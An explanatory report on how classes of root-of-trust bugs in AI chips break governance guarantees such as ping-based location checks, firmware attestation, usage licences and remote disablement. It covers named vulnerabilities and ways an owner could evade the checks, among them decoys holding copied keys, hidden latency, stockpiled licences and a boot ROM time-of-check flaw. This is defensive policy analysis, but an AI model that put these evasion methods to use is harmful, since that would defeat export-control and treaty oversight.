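# Which root-of-trust bugs break which AI chip governance guarantees

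## What do governance guarantees ask of the security hardware in an AI chip?

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of those. Regulators are interested in AI chips because they are scarce physical objects. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and send it around the world, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues observed in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), while only a few companies can make an advanced chip. The United States restricts which AI chips may go to China, but smugglers still get them there, as NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

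Several proposals would therefore require the chip itself to prove where it is, prove what software it runs, or stop working without a licence. A *governance guarantee* is a promise of this kind about a chip that a regulator or treaty partner relies on.

These guarantees all depend on the *root of trust*, the small part of a chip that everything else relies on and that nothing else checks. It consists of permanent start-up code, a set of fuses and one or more security processors. A bug there can let a chip send false reports, leak its secret key or exceed its limits. The part that has the bug determines which of these happens and which guarantee fails.

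### From power-on to measurement

When a chip powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, a short program that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Nobody can change this program afterwards, either to tamper with it or to correct a mistake.

The boot ROM reads the fuses, tiny elements that the factory can set once and never reset. Fuses record settings such as whether the chip's debugging ports stay open. They can also hold the *device key*, a secret key unique to one chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity and sign reports. The device key must never leave the chip, because anyone who copies it can impersonate that chip from anywhere.

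The chip then starts its firmware, the low-level software that runs its internal processors and that the manufacturer can update. The boot ROM starts the first piece of firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Each piece checks the next in the same way, a process called secure boot.

A valid signature shows who released a piece of firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws, and an old release with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature. The chip therefore also takes *measurements*, which are cryptographic digests of the firmware or settings it loaded. A digest is a short number that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Secure boot blocks unsigned code, and measured boot records which signed code ran.

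Many chips also tie their keys to their measurements. Under DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, the chip mixes its secret with the digest of the next piece of firmware at each step of start-up, so altered firmware gets different keys.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the widely used H100, are a real example of this, as far as outsiders can tell. NVIDIA publishes little about their security core, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the design together from patents, talks, forum posts and experiments with the driver. They marked several steps as informed guesses.

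By their account, up to four components start in order. On boards that have a separate security controller, it starts first, followed by three small processors inside the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and a unit called SEC2. The separate controller and the Foundation Security Processor's boot ROM both authenticate that processor's firmware, so forged firmware would have to pass two checks. The Foundation Security Processor then verifies the GPU System Processor's firmware, and the GPU System Processor verifies SEC2 by steps that no outsider has seen.

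NVIDIA's patents give SEC2 sole access to the device key and the job of producing signed reports, but an NVIDIA presentation assigns the reports to the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues point out that users don't need to know which is right. A regulator would need to know in order to work out which flaw would expose the key, and public documents don't settle the question.

### One attestation exchange

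*Attestation* means producing a signed report of a chip's identity and measurements. The *verifier* is the remote party or server that checks the report and decides whether to accept it. Many devices communicate with verifiers using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body DMTF that defines the messages a device uses to identify itself, report its measurements and set up an encrypted session.

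On Hopper, the verifier first identifies the chip by collecting a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the chip model, the NVIDIA unit that provisions new chips, the individual device, and an attestation key that the chip derives at start-up. The device key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports, so a thief with the device key could certify a new attestation key and sign reports with it.

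The GPU supplies the two lowest certificates, and the driver on the host computer supplies the other three. A hostile driver could supply a forged root certificate, so the verifier discards that one and uses its own copy. It then checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. *Revocation* means telling verifiers to stop accepting a key, a certificate or a firmware version.

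The verifier asks the chip for a report and sends a random challenge, a long number it has never used before. The chip must include this number in what it signs. Otherwise, an owner could record one good report and replay it for years.

The report contains 64 records, each with the digest of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Another block identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate and uses the version numbers to fetch reference values from another NVIDIA server. These are signed lists of the digests a healthy chip should have. The verifier compares the report with the lists record by record, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in an expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and start work.

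A successful check establishes only that something with a valid attestation key signed an acceptable set of digests. The verifier assumes that the key exists in only one chip, that the measurement code measured correctly, and that the reference lists contain no firmware with a serious vulnerability.

It also requires a good deal of trust in NVIDIA, which makes the chips, issues the certificates, runs the revocation server and writes the reference lists. A cloud customer who has already bought NVIDIA's product may not mind this, but a foreign government in a treaty with the United States probably would. Some designers of governance hardware therefore favour open designs such as Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started. Anyone can inspect its code and circuits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that one group of proposers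 recommends Caliptra or its relative OpenTitan for a processor that would supervise an AI chip.

### The guarantees that proposals want

**Location.** Export controls depend on where a chip is, and a chip has no built-in sense of place. The leading technical proposal is *ping-based location verification*, which bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its signed reply. The server sends a random challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server notes how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, and the message has to go out and return, so:

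distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip in 10 ms is at most 1,500 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, a 10 ms reply rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away and would need at least about 17 ms. A 30 ms reply only places the chip within 4,500 km, and the extra time could come from distance, a roundabout cable route or a slow computer.

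In practice the true distance is well below the bound, because signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light and every millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 150 km to the bound. The method is attractive because these errors all overstate the distance. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip look farther away.

The location check also depends on the reply coming from the chip in question, which physics does not guarantee. The timing locates whatever holds the device key. If the key has leaked, the server may be timing an ordinary computer in Singapore while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

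**Firmware and workload claims.** A regulator may want to know that a chip runs approved firmware, for example because that firmware contains the location check, and attestation already addresses this. Claims about the workload go further. A report by O'Gara and colleagues, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists claims about how much computing a training run used, what data and training techniques it used, and how chips were connected into a cluster. Start-up measurements cover none of these, because they record only what the chip loaded. Reporting on a training run requires trusted code that monitors the run while it is under way. The root of trust must also attest to that code and keep the owner's software from interfering with it.

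**Usage limits.** A *usage licence* is a signed message that lets one chip do a stated amount of work, after which the chip halts. Enforcing it requires hardware that attestation does not, chiefly a counter that the owner cannot roll back and a circuit that can stop the chip.

**Remote disablement.** If a chip needs a current licence to run, a regulator can disable it by not renewing the licence. No "off" command has to reach the chip, so the owner can't prevent this by disconnecting it from the network. Location checks are weaker in this respect, because a disconnected chip doesn't answer the ping but keeps working, and the regulator has to decide how to interpret the missing response.

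A chip's owner needs a guarantee that nobody else can stop the chip or spy on it. O'Gara and colleagues consider a mechanism acceptable only if it does not leak trade secrets or expose the owner's data to outsiders. They also note that AI may come to run essential services, where a successful attack could do serious harm. A licensing system adds to this danger, because anyone who stole the key that signs licences, or found a flaw in the circuit that checks them, might gain power over chips in other people's data centres.

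Under a treaty, each state would rely on guarantees about the other's chips and want protection for its own. These demands conflict because a root of trust that its owner cannot tamper with is also hard for its owner to examine. An owner who cannot examine it has to trust that it does only what was agreed.

### The owner as attacker

The person with the strongest motive to defeat an AI chip's governance mechanism is the one who bought the chip. That person has physical access to it, as much time as needed and no one watching, and may work for a state. Most computer security instead protects a device's owner from strangers. A phone's root of trust, for example, protects the buyer's data from thieves.

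Hopper's security features partly address this situation. NVIDIA built them for *confidential computing*, in which a customer rents a GPU from a cloud company and wants to keep data secret from that company, so the design treats the machine's operator as hostile. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may have physical access to the GPU, try to load malicious firmware, change the GPU's settings, and tap the connection between the GPU and the main processor.

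The threat model excludes two things that matter for governance. The first is attacks that open the chip package and probe the wiring between the GPU's cores and its memory. These are considered highly impractical, so Hopper does not encrypt the data in its on-package memory. That assumption is reasonable in a cloud, where a rogue technician would have to open a GPU while a customer was using it, without anyone noticing. It is much less reasonable when the attacker can buy twenty chips and destroy nineteen of them in a laboratory, learning from each. The second exclusion is interruption of service. The designers did not try to prevent this because a cloud operator can always shut a machine off. Under a governance regime, however, an owner who cuts the chip's connection may be hiding it.

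A governance verifier also has to run where the chip's owner can't control it. On Hopper, the verifier usually runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. This works for the tenant, who wants to know whether the GPU is in good order. But an owner who wants to deceive a regulator could make a verifier under their control report success.

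The system has received little outside scrutiny, and the driver's kernel module is the only part with public source code. Gu and colleagues scanned about four million register locations that the host computer can address on an H100 in confidential mode. Nearly all returned zero, as they should when the chip hides its controls, but 1,042 returned other values. No public document explains what most of those 1,042 locations do. A regulator who relies on the chip today therefore relies on NVIDIA's private assurance about them, and a determined owner has good reason to explore them, although the nonzero values are not themselves evidence of a vulnerability.

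O'Gara and colleagues call for protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, potentially including states. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, non-state groups and nation-states, and argues that the sensible standard is a chip that shows evidence of tampering, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than one that nobody can open. A state with a good laboratory can probably open any chip, which supports this standard. But evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector sees it. No inspector will see a smuggled chip in an undeclared building, so its security depends entirely on the defences inside it.

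### What chips have now and what is still a proposal

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have signed firmware, device keys and attestation from Hopper onwards. On November 30, 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small part of the world's stock. O'Gara and colleagues write that a single leading developer trains at the scale of 100,000 H100s.

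Fleet Intelligence relies on the root of trust for only some of its functions. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction, the customer installs the tool's agent on the server. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the location check combines server telemetry with communication delays. The tool also includes cryptographic attestation, which so far supports the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations that followed Hopper, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. Unless the chip signs it, telemetry from a program on the owner's own server is about as trustworthy as the owner. That may be enough when an honest company wants to show an auditor where its chips are, but it is less likely to be enough when the owner is a smuggler.

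Metering is further behind. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and its traffic with other chips, but NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them. Ansari judges them the weakest basis for a meter that has to withstand an adversary. His survey rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and puts on-chip metering on the third step, for plausible ideas without a working prototype. He cites an estimate that development at a leading chip company would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

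The survey also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. These are metering, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and enforcement in hardware. So there are no field failures of usage licences on AI chips to study, and researchers have to infer what can go wrong from other devices that use the same kinds of parts. Attestation on GPUs, by contrast, is a working system that they can attack directly.

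### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips, is the closest thing to a legal mandate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques feasible at the time.

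The quoted clause calls for the location guarantee, but not for a usage limit or a way to switch chips off. The chip itself doesn't have to supply the proof, because the clause's definition of a mechanism includes physical measures such as periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations (here, statements by the firm rather than signed reports from a chip) and location pings.

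The main dispute has been over feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when reporters asked. The company's decision three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for tracking customers who cooperate. It does not settle whether tracking would work on customers who do not. Researchers have begun to examine location methods with such customers in mind. For example, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assesses the methods' viability,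 cost-effectiveness and value for enforcement.

As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to passage but not yet law. Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill was under way by July. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report excerpted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and that Bloomberg expected the text of the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

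Much depends on which of the permitted mechanisms the Commerce Department chooses. If it chooses only audits and inventories, a flaw in a GPU's root of trust will hardly affect enforcement, because inspectors will physically count the hardware. If it chooses pings, the device key becomes evidence in export-control cases, and the government will need to know how that key could leak.

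## Which kind of bug breaks which guarantee?

The owner of an AI chip could attack its root of trust in many ways, from exploiting a programming mistake in the firmware to reading the fuses under a microscope. For a regulator, the technique matters less than what the owner gains from it, and there are three main possibilities.

A *false evidence* bug lets the owner make the chip sign untrue statements, but not copy its device key. A *copied device key* bug lets the owner sign statements in the chip's name on any computer. A *disabled limit* bug lets the chip keep working when it should halt, although its key is still secret and its reports are still true.

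The harm a bug does also depends on how many chips it affects and whether the manufacturer can repair chips already in use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. By that standard, a regulator can tolerate a slow and expensive per-device break, which the owner has to repeat on every chip, but not a class break, which works on every chip of a model. A firmware flaw that an update can fix does less lasting harm than a flaw in the permanent boot ROM. Which guarantee fails, however, depends on what must be true for each one to hold, not on how many chips are affected or whether they can be repaired.

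### Location

A ping-based location check works only if the owner cannot predict the server's challenge, only the chip being checked can sign the reply, and the server converts time into distance using a speed that no signal can exceed.

Suppose a chip is in Shenzhen, but its owner says it is in Singapore, where the server is. A false-evidence bug lets the owner make the chip sign any statement, including one that it is in Singapore. But a valid reply must also include the server's challenge, which doesn't exist until the server sends it. The challenge has to travel to Shenzhen and the signature has to travel back, which takes about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The owner can't make the chip seem nearer than it is, so the location bound holds.

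The owner could not succeed by having the chip sign a huge number of challenges in advance and storing the answers in Singapore, because there are too many possible challenges. For a similar problem in licensing, Petrie calculates that a new 128-bit random number has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones.

If the key is copied, the second condition no longer holds. The owner can put a computer that holds the key next to the server. That computer can answer within a millisecond, so the server will calculate that the chip is at most 150 km away. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns of this attack, in which an adversary moves the real chip and leaves a decoy behind to answer.

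Disabling a limit affects none of the three conditions. An owner who has unlocked a chip in Shenzhen still can't make it respond as if it were in Singapore. But if the chip was supposed to halt when it didn't respond, the owner may now have less reason to let it respond at all.

The third condition can fail without any bug. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a distance formula based on the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. With this formula, a 10 ms round trip gives a maximum distance of 1,000 km, compared with 1,500 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. An owner with a radio link faster than fibre could therefore keep a chip farther away than the formula allows and still pass. Using the vacuum speed prevents this, but IAPS expects that many honest chips, perhaps more than half, would then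 reply too slowly to pass.

A server that tolerates slow replies also lets an owner keep the chip farther away than it appears. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio inside the GPU's package and timing its replies through a nearby base station. The time limit is set so that 99.9% of honest replies pass. Every millisecond between the fastest honest reply and that limit lets an owner hide about 100 km of fibre between the chip and the base station. In the paper's simulations, the gap was 2.60 ms on a low-latency 5G service, enough to hide about 260 km, and 39.28 ms on ordinary 5G, enough to hide about 3,900 km. The simulated cell served a single chip and had no other traffic, so the gap could be larger in a real cell.

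Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the permitted distance of each one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applied this method to a cloud GPU. The method accepted the true data-centre location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones. Because two false locations remained possible, a regulator may not be able to tell which country a chip is in even when the check works perfectly.

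### Reports about firmware and workloads

A firmware report is reliable only if the chip measures its firmware accurately and no one else has the chip's signing key. False evidence violates the first condition and a copied key violates the second, so either one breaks the guarantee. The verifier can't detect a false report by timing it, because a false digest takes no longer to arrive than a true one.

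An owner can disable a limit without making the chip's firmware report false. For example, if the owner tampers with the wires that carry readings from the chip's usage meter, the chip still loads the approved firmware and correctly reports this. A regulator could then wrongly conclude from the report that the limit is working.

Workload records need everything that firmware reports need, plus a monitor that captures all the work. False evidence and a copied key break workload records for the same reasons they break firmware reports. A disabled limit may damage the records too, because if they rely on the same meter as the licence check, an undercount will affect both.

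How much physical protection a chip needs depends on whether the guarantee reports past work or limits future work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure. It argues that an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough to verify past work, provided that an owner could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. It says that promises about future work also require the enclosure to permanently disable the chip before an attacker gets through. This distinction seems right, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can stop trusting the chip's old reports but can't undo a training run the chip has already completed.

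### Usage limits and remote disablement

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that limits how much a chip can be used. Each licence names one chip, has its own number and allows a fixed count of clock cycles. In the paper's example, a licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days of work at two billion cycles per second.

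Before accepting a licence, the chip checks that the licence names that chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator signed the licence. A meter then counts down the allowance as the chip works, and the chip halts at zero. The limit holds only if the chip is running the firmware that makes these checks, its record of used licences is safe from tampering, the meter counts correctly, and the halt works.

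A leaked device key does not unlock the chip. The chip checks licences with the regulator's public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one, so even an owner who has read every secret in the chip can't write a valid licence. False evidence doesn't unlock the chip either, because the chip doesn't use its own reports to determine whether to keep working.

Both do let the owner lie about licences already used. Petrie worries that owners will save up licences so that they can keep using their chips if the regulator stops issuing new ones. He suggests that the regulator require a signed report that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. An owner who can forge that report can still save up licences.

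Suppose the regulator issues one week's licence at a time. An owner who leaves the chip idle for half of each week, but reports full use, will have saved up 26 weeks of licensed use after a year. If the regulator then stops issuing licences, the chip can run for another half a year.

The chip never does more work in total than the regulator licensed, so the usage limit holds. But the regulator can no longer stop the chip quickly, which weakens remote disablement. To build up this reserve, the owner must first leave an expensive chip idle.

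### The table

The table below assumes a simple design. The location server accepts only replies signed with the device key, each licence names one chip and carries the regulator's signature, and the regulator doesn't make licences conditional on location or workload reports. A dagger marks cells that could change under a different design.

| Guarantee | False evidence, key still secret | Copied device key | Disabled limit |
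|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Intact†: the challenge must still reach the real chip | Broken†: a decoy near the server can answer | Intact: the timing does not depend on the limit |
| Firmware report | Broken: the chip can sign a digest of firmware it did not load | Broken: the owner can write the report on any computer | Intact: the chip still reports what it loaded |
| Workload record | Broken: the chip can sign a false record | Broken: the owner can write the record on any computer | Weakened†: the record may rely on the same faulty meter |
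| Usage limit | Intact†: the chip checks the regulator's signature, not its own reports | Intact†: the device key cannot sign a licence | Broken: the chip works beyond its allowance |
| Remote disablement | Weakened†: the owner can hide unused licences | Weakened†: the owner can hide unused licences | Broken: the chip no longer needs a licence |

### Design choices that change the table

A bug that lets an owner produce false evidence can also break location verification if the chip's device key certifies other keys. Many chips use the device key this way, as Hopper does with its attestation key. An owner who can make the chip sign anything might make it certify a key generated on a laptop. If the location server accepts that key, the laptop can answer location checks from Singapore while the chip is somewhere else. This gives the owner almost as much as extracting the device key would.

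The CHIPS Alliance (2025), which maintains the Caliptra specification, considers a related case in which a thief who knows a chip's fused secret creates a set of false subordinate keys. It advises the buyer to register the key directly below the device key when the chip arrives, and then to reject any other key at that level, even if the device key has signed it. A location server could apply the same rule to the key that signs its pings. But chips that follow DICE derive some of their keys from their firmware, so the server might have to register a new key after each firmware update.

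*5G CATS* could have a similar weakness. The chip uses its identity key to set up a temporary session key with the server, then protects each timed reply with the session key. If a bug let the owner substitute their own contribution to this exchange, they would know the session key. The design also times the exchange, so the chip would have to be nearby during it. After that, the owner could move the chip and leave a decoy to answer, if the decoy could also use the chip's mobile subscription.

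**How the server handles delays.** The location bound also assumes that the server counts the whole round trip as possible travel time. If it doesn't, the chip's owner can distort the result without any bug in the chip. Some methods subtract the time the chip should need to compute its answer, so an owner who speeds up the computation can make the chip seem nearer. Other methods estimate a position from the pattern of delays to several servers, and the owner can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites research in which added delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

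Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its small manufacturing differences instead of by a device key. A server sends the GPU a random seed, the GPU runs a test that depends on the seed, and the server compares the result with one recorded before sale. In tests on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, they identified the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs.

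This method uses no location key that could be stolen, so a copied device key would not break the location guarantee. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract from the response time. An owner who made the test 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km of fibre. The owner might also learn to simulate the chip. Tee and Happel acknowledge both problems, but their experiment did not test resistance to either. For now, fingerprints look more useful as an additional check than as a replacement for keys.

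**Secrets used for licensing.** An attacker can't unlock a chip with a key copied from it if the chip stores only the regulator's public key. But Petrie also sketches a version in which the chip and the regulator share a secret key, in case quantum computers can one day forge ordinary signatures. Anyone who extracts that shared key can forge licences for the part of the chip that uses it.

The security of licensing also depends on whether each licence identifies a specific chip. In Petrie's off-switch design, each licence is issued for a random number that the chip has just generated. This makes licences hard to stockpile, because the chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. If the licence specifies only that number, the regulator needs another way to know which chip generated it. An owner with a key copied from an approved chip could pass off a smuggled chip's number as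 the approved chip's and receive a licence that unlocks the smuggled chip. Requiring the licence to identify the chip as well would prevent this.

**Licences that depend on other evidence.** In several proposals, a chip gets a licence only if it passes another check. IAPS discusses disabling chips whose location the regulator can't verify. Petrie and Aarne suggest making new licences depend on evidence that the chip has followed the rules so far. In *5G CATS*, each time the chip passes a location check, the server sends it a short lease to keep computing, and the chip halts when the lease expires.

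This gives the regulator a way to act on bad evidence, but it also makes the guarantees fail together. Under *5G CATS*, an owner with a working decoy in an approved area would receive genuine leases and could forward them to the real chip elsewhere. The chip would then run where it should not, even though the owner has not forged a licence or disabled the limit. Similarly, if licences depend on workload reports, an owner who uses a bug to produce false reports gets genuine licences. A regulator that combines guarantees in this way should treat the usage limit as no stronger than the evidence used to grant licences.

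### How one bug leads to another

An owner with a copied device key can always produce false evidence too, because they can sign anything with it. In the simple design, the key does not let them disable the limit. Disabling the limit may give the owner neither the key nor false evidence. For instance, cutting a wire to the meter reveals no key and changes no report.

The most damaging bugs let the owner run their own code inside the root of trust, because that code can often do all three of the following: request signatures on false statements, copy the device key if software can read it, and skip the licence check if firmware performs it. Designers can prevent each of these even when the owner's code is running, but doing so takes deliberate effort.

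Caliptra is designed to protect the device key. Its boot ROM can make the hardware sign with that key but cannot read it, and each later stage of start-up has its own key, which is hidden from the next stage. Code that takes over the last stage can therefore copy only that stage's key. The key's certificate identifies the firmware it belongs to, so a verifier can reject that firmware once the flaw is known. Code that takes over the boot ROM would be worse, because it could use the device key to certify any keys the owner chooses, even without reading it.

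Petrie's off-switch protects the limit instead. It spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which checks licences independently and controls an operation the chip needs. The circuits don't rely on anything outside themselves, including the security processor. An owner who took over that processor could produce false reports but would still have to defeat most of the circuits to use the chip freely. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have room for defences against power analysis and voltage glitches. He also points out that the alternative, a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. If that processor both signs the reports and enforces the limit, one successful attack on it could break every guarantee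 in the table.

The effect of a bug also depends on when the owner's code takes over. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage glitch that makes secure boot accept unsigned firmware, which can omit the licence check and so disable the limit. But if an earlier stage still measures the firmware correctly, the chip will report a digest that doesn't match the approved firmware, and under DICE it will also derive different keys. The owner then has an unlocked chip that can't pass attestation. If the owner instead exploits a flaw in approved firmware after the chip has measured it, the chip already has a clean measurement and the keys that go with it, even though it now also runs code that the measurement doesn't cover.

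## How can a chip report a clean state that it does not have?

A valid signature proves which key signed a report, but not that the report is true. The owner of an AI chip can therefore deceive a verifier without stealing the device key. The owner might change the firmware after the chip measures it, make the chip sign an old measurement, exploit a verifier that checks too little, or pass off a genuine report from another machine as this chip's.

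### Firmware that changes after the check

A chip measures its firmware before running it. If someone alters the firmware after the measurement but before it runs, the chip runs the altered version while reporting the measurement of the original. Engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw.

In August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed CVE-2026-11835, a flaw of this kind in its boot ROM. The flaw affects the update reset, a restart that installs new firmware. This is one of the four start-up routes in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification.

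During the update, the new firmware sits in a staging area, a region of memory outside Caliptra's core. The ROM verifies the firmware and then loads it into Caliptra's own instruction memory. According to *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the ROM did not check that the staging address it received matched the one configured in the hardware. An attacker could supply a different address, in memory they could write to, and alter the firmware after the ROM had verified it. Attestation would still report the digest of the original firmware.

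This gets around Caliptra's practice of identifying the firmware in the certificate for each stage's key, because the reported digest belongs to approved firmware and the verifier has no reason to reject it. The verifier could still refuse every chip with the affected ROM, but that would also exclude honest owners.

The attack works only under demanding conditions. Caliptra must be in "subsystem mode", in which it operates alongside a second processor called the MCU, and the attacker must already control the MCU's firmware. The integrator (the company that builds Caliptra into its chip) must also have left unprotected some memory that both processors can reach.

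ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 have the flaw, and Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists version 2.1.2 as unaffected. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, gives 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the version with the fix, and its list of affected ROM releases contains only 2.1.0. A verifier or regulator who relied on that entry to list acceptable chips could approve chips with the vulnerable 2.1.1 ROM.

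Few chips in use are likely to have this ROM yet. The dated builds that OSV lists as affected come from February and March 2026, and a new chip design often takes a year or more to reach data centres. The case matters more as evidence about the kind of root of trust that people who propose governance hardware recommend. Caliptra's code is public, and two consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days testing it, including the ROM. They confirmed that the developers had fixed every problem in their report. A later version introduced the August flaw. An audit covers only the code that exists when it is done, so a regulator would need a new one for each ROM release.

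### What the severity score leaves out

The Caliptra project gave CVE-2026-11835 a medium severity score of 5.6 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. OSV shows 5.7 for the same ratings. CVSS combines ratings of how hard an attack is with ratings of the harm it does. The score is lower because this attack has high complexity and requires local access, high privileges and particular conditions. The project rated the harm to the chip's own integrity as high, the harm to its confidentiality as low, and the harm to other systems as none.

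These ratings make sense for a cloud company that owns the chip and wants to keep strangers out, but they fit less well when the owner is the attacker. An owner already has local access, can repeat a timing-dependent attack in private until it works, and only has to restart the chip if a failed attempt crashes it.

The high-privileges rating still matters, because buying a chip does not give the owner control of its MCU firmware, which Caliptra also verifies. But an owner could gain that control through a second flaw, and the project had disclosed a candidate in June 2026. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes a mistake in Caliptra's runtime firmware that let an update of the MCU's firmware skip verification. NVIDIA's offensive security team found the flaw, which scored 7.2. It was present in runtime version 2.1.0 but not in 2.1.1,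 so a chip with ROM 2.1.0 and runtime 2.1.0 would have had both flaws. Neither vulnerability record mentions the other, and an attacker would still need the unprotected memory. Even so, the separate scores are a poor guide to what an owner could do with both flaws.

Of the ratings in the CVSS score, "none" for harm to other systems fits a governance regime worst. If a regulator clears a data centre because of a false report, most of the harm occurs outside the chip. CVSS lets organisations adjust a published score to their own circumstances, and a regulator should do so. Rating each chip model separately would also help, because the same ROM flaw is harmless on a model whose integrator protected the memory but could invalidate every firmware report on a model whose integrator did not.

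### Reports that go out of date

A report can also be true when the chip signs it and false a moment later. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrated this on an AMD server processor. AMD's SEV-SNP feature creates confidential virtual machines, which are meant to keep the server's operator out. The attackers controlled the server's software, including the motherboard's start-up firmware, but did not touch the hardware.

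AMD's attestation report shows whether a virtual machine is in debug mode, which lets the operator read and write the virtual machine's memory. Schlüter and colleagues left debug mode off during attestation and turned it on afterwards. This took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials, and the virtual machine could not detect the change.

More frequent attestation would not fully solve the problem. AMD's security processor computes the digest of a virtual machine's initial contents once, when the machine starts, and returns that stored value on request. A report requested an hour later contains the same digest, whatever has happened since. To know what a chip is currently running, a regulator needs the chip to take a new measurement and needs assurance that nobody can tamper with the stored result.

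### A new signature on an old measurement

The verifier's random challenge stops an owner from replaying an old report, but it proves only that the signature is new. If the chip stores its measurements between start-up and signing, an owner who can change the stored value can replace it with an old one and have the chip sign that.

An attack called BadRAM made SEV-SNP report a clean state that it did not have. Researchers from KU Leuven, the University of Lübeck and the University of Birmingham made the attack public in December 2024. One of them, Wilke (2025), reprinted the paper, which gives the full account, in his dissertation, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*.

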